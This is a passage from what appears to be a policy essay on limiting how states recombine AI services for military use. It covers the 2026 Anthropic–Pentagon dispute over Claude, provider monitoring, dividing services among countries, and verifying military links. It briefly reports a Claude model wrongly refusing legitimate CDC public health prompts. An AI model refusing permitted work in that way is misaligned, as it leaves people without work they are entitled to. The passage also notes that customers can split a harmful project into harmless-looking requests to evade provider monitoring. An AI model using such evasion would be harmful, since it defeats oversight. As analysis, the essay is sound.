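| Data centers running civilian services | Hospital, freight and other services until they move elsewhere | Copies of the models at other sites |
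| Orchestration layer | One installation | Software that engineers can reinstall |
| Link to military data and weapons | Military use of the system until the army repairs it | All the civilian services |

Only the last target can be attacked without also disrupting civilian use, but it lies inside the armed forces' own networks, so attacking it could start the war that sabotage was meant to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, which would reduce the risk to data centers that only run consumer services. AI Frontiers doubts that the United States or China could make that distinction accurately and in time.

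Threats may also fail to deter. Researchers at RAND have objected that a state that gives up its AI project in response to a threat loses the same thing it would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report this objection, answer that threats can still slow a project, make its owner spend money on protection, and steer it away from the riskiest methods. With services, a state would have to give up software that its economy uses every day, so it would be even less likely to comply, and a rival would have to do enormous civilian damage to punish it.

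The lack of a good target probably makes limited attacks on services less tempting than attacks on one large project. It may also leave a frightened rival with fewer choices. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become highly resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence will rest on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Spreading services among many companies could have the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

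Other writers prefer to reduce the benefit of attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI companies and infrastructure more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Better defenses for the rival could help too. In the strait example, if these defenses halve the drop, from 0.3 to 0.15, a suspicion of 0.29 gives p − dq = 0.089, and the rival has no reason to fight.

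The rising state can reduce its rival's loss of relative power by giving away or limiting some of its own new strength. Fearon notes that the rising state may gain from this, because it removes the rival's reason to attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their neighbors compensating gains for the same purpose. Neighbors could see who held a province, but a limit on combining software services will reassure a rival only if the rival can tell that the limit is real.

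## Limits on recombination that a rival could check

A government that wants to reassure its rivals could accept limits on how it combines AI services. Companies that supply the models can forbid certain uses or monitor what their customers do. Governments can spread the services among several companies or countries so that nobody holds the full set, or they can show one another which services their armed forces have connected. A limit is reassuring only if it holds even when a government badly wants to break it, and if a rival can check that it is holding.

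### Anthropic's restrictions on Claude

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly tested supplier restrictions. The dispute was over Claude, the first large language model in the Maven Smart System.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

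Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. "At some level, you have to trust your military," he said, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

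If Michael was right about the law, the dispute was mostly about who should decide. But *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers. If the source is right, the restriction on surveillance would have affected real work.

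On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

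Anthropic refused. On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal in early March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

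Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had misused one of the laws. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its own AI supplier.

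On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, called the model "still unpredictable" at the hearing in May. That concern applies to any large language model, including the ones that replaced Claude.

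On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven, since the Pentagon could still prefer another supplier.

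### How long the replacement took

Replacing Claude took a little over seven months. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products that American forces were using in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

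On October 5, about five weeks after the 180 days ran out, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre reprinted the story as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

The government still did some business with Anthropic in the meantime. Lin's ruling cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

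It is harder to tell what the armed forces lost, because no public test compares Maven before and after the change. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he had a clear interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so the remark is weak evidence about whether the new models are worse than Claude.

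The known consequences are months of engineering work during a war and, by Anthropic's account, billions of dollars in lost business for the company. Some contractors also had to replace Claude. An investor told CNBC that ten defense companies in one fund's portfolio were doing so, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

### Why the refusal did not stop Maven

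There is no public sign that Maven ever had to run without a language model. Trump's order let the Pentagon keep using Claude during the transition, and he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. In any case, once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not change the model, shut it down or see what users asked, and the two restrictions existed only in a contract.

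The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to any lawful use, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's objections. The Pentagon had approved xAI for classified work that same week, making it the second company with that approval, after Anthropic.

Refusal works as a limit only if every adequate supplier refuses. If each of four suppliers had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, all four would refuse only one time in 16. Real companies watch one another, so they might refuse together, but each would also know that it could win the business by agreeing to sell.

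A supplier's next refusal will probably matter even less. Michael called relying on one model a mistake and said the Pentagon now wants several. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* recommends much the same design for safety, because a system with no critical component can tolerate an untrustworthy one. Such a system can also keep working if a supplier withdraws over how the army uses its model.

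A supplier has more power over a foreign customer that reaches the model through the internet, because it can close the account. Even with a domestic customer, a refusal might have worked better before Anthropic handed over the model, or if Claude had been much better than its competitors. The dispute shows only that one company could not stop an established system when substitutes for its model were readily available.

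Anthropic's restrictions were never much use to a foreign rival. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect other countries, and the ban on lethal autonomous warfare left the Pentagon free to use Claude for logistics, planning and cyberattacks. A rival can read a published policy but cannot see whether an army obeys it, and in this case neither could Anthropic. The rival did learn that the American government would punish a leading company rather than accept two limits on its use of AI.

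Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which is harder to get around than a contract. But a foreign rival could not count on a developer to resist requests from the developer's own government for long. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude hampered legitimate public health work by refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before approving it, so it has a chance to find unwelcome refusals before they affect an operation.

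### Provider monitoring

A company that runs an AI service on its own computers can examine requests as they arrive, refuse some of them and close suspicious accounts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Such monitoring could stop a foreign army from openly using a civilian planning service.

Monitoring by the provider is much less useful against the provider's own government. A safeguard in the version of Claude for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Armed forces have good reasons to keep a company from reading classified requests, but the provider then cannot monitor the customer that a foreign rival worries about most.

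A customer can also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Providers can look for patterns across many requests, but dangerous customers are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million business customers are assembling a military system. If the provider's monitoring flags 90% of those 100 and 1% of the rest, it flags 90 dangerous customers and 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged customers is dangerous, and engineering firms or hospitals may lose service while the provider investigates.

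A rival learns nothing from monitoring unless someone reports the results to it. The provider could publish totals, such as how many military customers it had refused, but the rival would have to trust a company under another government's laws. Sharing individual records would be more convincing but would expose customers' secrets. Foreign customers might also fear that the provider's own government was reading their requests. That fear would give them a reason to run downloaded models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them.

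### Dividing services among companies and countries

Drexler (2019) suggested dividing complementary capabilities among several organizations, so that an army lacking one essential service could not complete the system, whatever it intended. For instance, one company might run freight planning, another engineering design and a third network security, with rules against sharing models or data.

Within a single country, the government can undo this division. It can buy all three services, or order the companies to cooperate. Hegseth, for example, recently threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, though he did not carry out the threat. The division would still help a rival a little if merging the services required visible contracts or new laws, but classified contracts would be much harder to see.

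Dividing the services among countries is more convincing because a rival could supply one of them. The rival would then know from its own records, without an inspector, what the other country was using, and it could withdraw the service in a crisis. But if the service also schedules food deliveries or repairs hospital networks, withdrawing it would hurt civilians, and the other country would be relying on a potential enemy for basic needs. Few governments would accept that for long without preparing a substitute.

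The division delays an army for as long as it takes to replace the services it lacks. If it lacks two and can develop one replacement in four months and the other in ten, working on both at once, the delay is ten months. If an open-weight model can do the slower job after a month of adaptation, the delay falls to four months. If the same model can do both jobs, the delay may fall to a month or two.

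Open-weight models weaken this limit permanently, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. A license does not help much, as Chinese military researchers' use of Llama showed.

A division based on data and equipment would last longer, because a downloaded model does not come with a foreign port's cargo records or a large data center. It would also place a heavier burden on civilian users, who need good data and computers as much as armies do.

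### Transparency about military links

Governments could limit how their armed forces connect AI services, rather than the services themselves, and let rivals check those connections. Inspectors would examine the software that coordinates the services, its links to military data and the interfaces through which it can send orders. Few civilian services need these links, so limiting them would harm the civilian economy less than limiting the services.

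The difficulty is to let a rival check the links without showing it everything else. Drexler's answer is structured transparency, which means negotiating arrangements that reveal particular facts while protecting other secrets. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists several tools for this:

- automatic removal of sensitive details
- limits on which questions inspectors may ask, and how often
- fixed periods during which they have access
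- permissions that require several parties to agree
- AI that searches for suspicious patterns, under rules about what it may flag and report

Two governments could promise not to connect their civilian planning services to live drone video, army stock records or weapons. Software chosen by both could read each orchestration layer's connection logs, delete the names of customers and cargoes, and report only whether a forbidden connection had existed that month. If one had, both governments would have to approve a closer look.

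A country with a system like Maven has already made such connections and is unlikely to give them up. It might still let a rival check something narrower, such as whether the software can send an order to a weapon without a person's approval. This check could reduce the rival's fear of an attack that no human had ordered, though it would not limit how well the system plans a campaign.

These checks would still miss a second, hidden orchestration layer. If the logs were false, an inspector might also clear a declared system that had forbidden links. Chip-level attestation, in which hardware uses cryptography to certify how it was used without revealing the work itself, might help against false records. The certificate could help show how much computing a data center had done, but not necessarily whether the software planned deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

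### Why inspection also helps spies

Daley draws on an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman of why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later war. The problem is worst when a state cannot learn enough by watching from outside, and when forbidden and permitted activities share a building. Both conditions often hold for AI services. An inspector who reads a freight planner's logs to confirm that it has no link to the army might also learn which port's bombing would cause the worst shortages.

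Better monitoring technology could let inspectors learn more from less access, but Daley argues that it can also make agreement harder. If software can extract more from each record, the inspected state has more to lose by sharing it. The inspector can also store the records and analyze them years later with better AI, so the inspected state has to guess what future systems might find.

Suppose a rival needs a certain number of log records a day to be confident that a state is complying, and the state will share only a limited number.

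| Monitoring technology | Records the rival needs | Records the state will share | Is agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's analysis | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Better analysis | 25 | 15 | No |
| Better analysis, with reliable filtering | 25 | 50 | Yes |

Better analysis lowers both numbers. Agreement fails in the second row because the state's willingness to share falls by more than the rival's need.

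Domestic politics can widen the gap. When a state restricts access because it fears spying, inspectors are less certain of their findings, and opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the state's fear of spying.

The third row of the table depends on what Daley calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to separate the answer they need from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filtering works across a whole agreement against a determined government. Filtering also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the answer with satellite images and other sources.

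Governments could test filters together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did similar work on nuclear test monitoring and developed methods that later became part of a treaty, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks tests for AI would need much shorter cycles because the technology changes quickly.

His main example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare very large AI training runs in advance. Recomposition would be harder to monitor, because an army can connect existing services without such a run.

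Even perfect filters would not give both sides a reason to join. A government that expects a lasting advantage from its AI would lose some of it by giving its rivals warning. Transparency is more plausible between countries when none of them is sure who will be ahead.

### Verifiably defensive deployments

Drexler's proposal for verified defenses on a very large scale would make a military system that a country built by combining its AI services less useful for attack, so it would not need to stop the country from combining them.

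*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that people who ask whether a technology favors offense or defense usually assume that both sides deploy similar amounts. If it takes three defensive drones to stop one attacking drone, offense has the advantage drone for drone, but 1,000 attackers would still fail against 10,000 defenders. Verification would have to ensure that nobody secretly built another 5,000 attackers.

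Verification would also have to establish that the defensive drones could not support an invasion. A short-range drone that cannot hit ground targets might pass a hardware inspection, but the planning service that positions it could also help plan an attack. Inspectors would therefore learn more from the drones and their bases than from the software.

Drexler does not expect governments to adopt this policy soon. He wants analysts to prepare plans that leaders could use late in the competition, when the risks are more obvious. In his view, an imperfect method of verification can help build a better one, so confidence can grow in stages. This may work if AI speeds up inspection as much as it speeds up weapons, but a late start leaves less time for tests and mistakes.

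### Comparing the limits

The entries in this table are judgments. Division appears twice because it works so differently within a country and between countries.

| Limit | Cost to civilian use | Visibility to a rival | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier restrictions | Low, apart from some wrongly refused requests | Low, because a published policy does not show what an army does | Easy if other suppliers are willing |
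| Provider monitoring | Moderate, because of false alarms and lost privacy | Very low unless the provider shares its records | Easy, because a government can exempt its own forces |
| Division within one country | Moderate, because companies cannot easily combine their services | Low to moderate | Easy for a government that can buy from the companies or compel them |
| Division among countries | High, because civilians depend on foreign suppliers | High for a rival that supplies an essential service | Slow without a substitute, fast with a good open-weight model |
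| Transparency about military links | Low if inspectors keep to those links | High for declared systems, low for hidden ones | Easy, but the rival notices when inspections stop |

The limits that burden civilians least are also easy to reverse. They can still be useful if a rival notices the reversal in time to respond. Expelling inspectors alerts a rival, but an army may replace an AI supplier in secret.

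Whether that notice is enough depends on how quickly the army can finish its system. Suppose the army needs three months to connect its services after expelling the inspectors, and its rival needs four to strengthen its defenses. The rival is then a month short. If the army also depends on a foreign service that takes six months to replace, and starts on the replacement only after the inspectors leave, the rival has two months to spare. But if the army can instead adapt an open-weight model in one month, connecting the services is again the slowest step, and the rival is again a month short.
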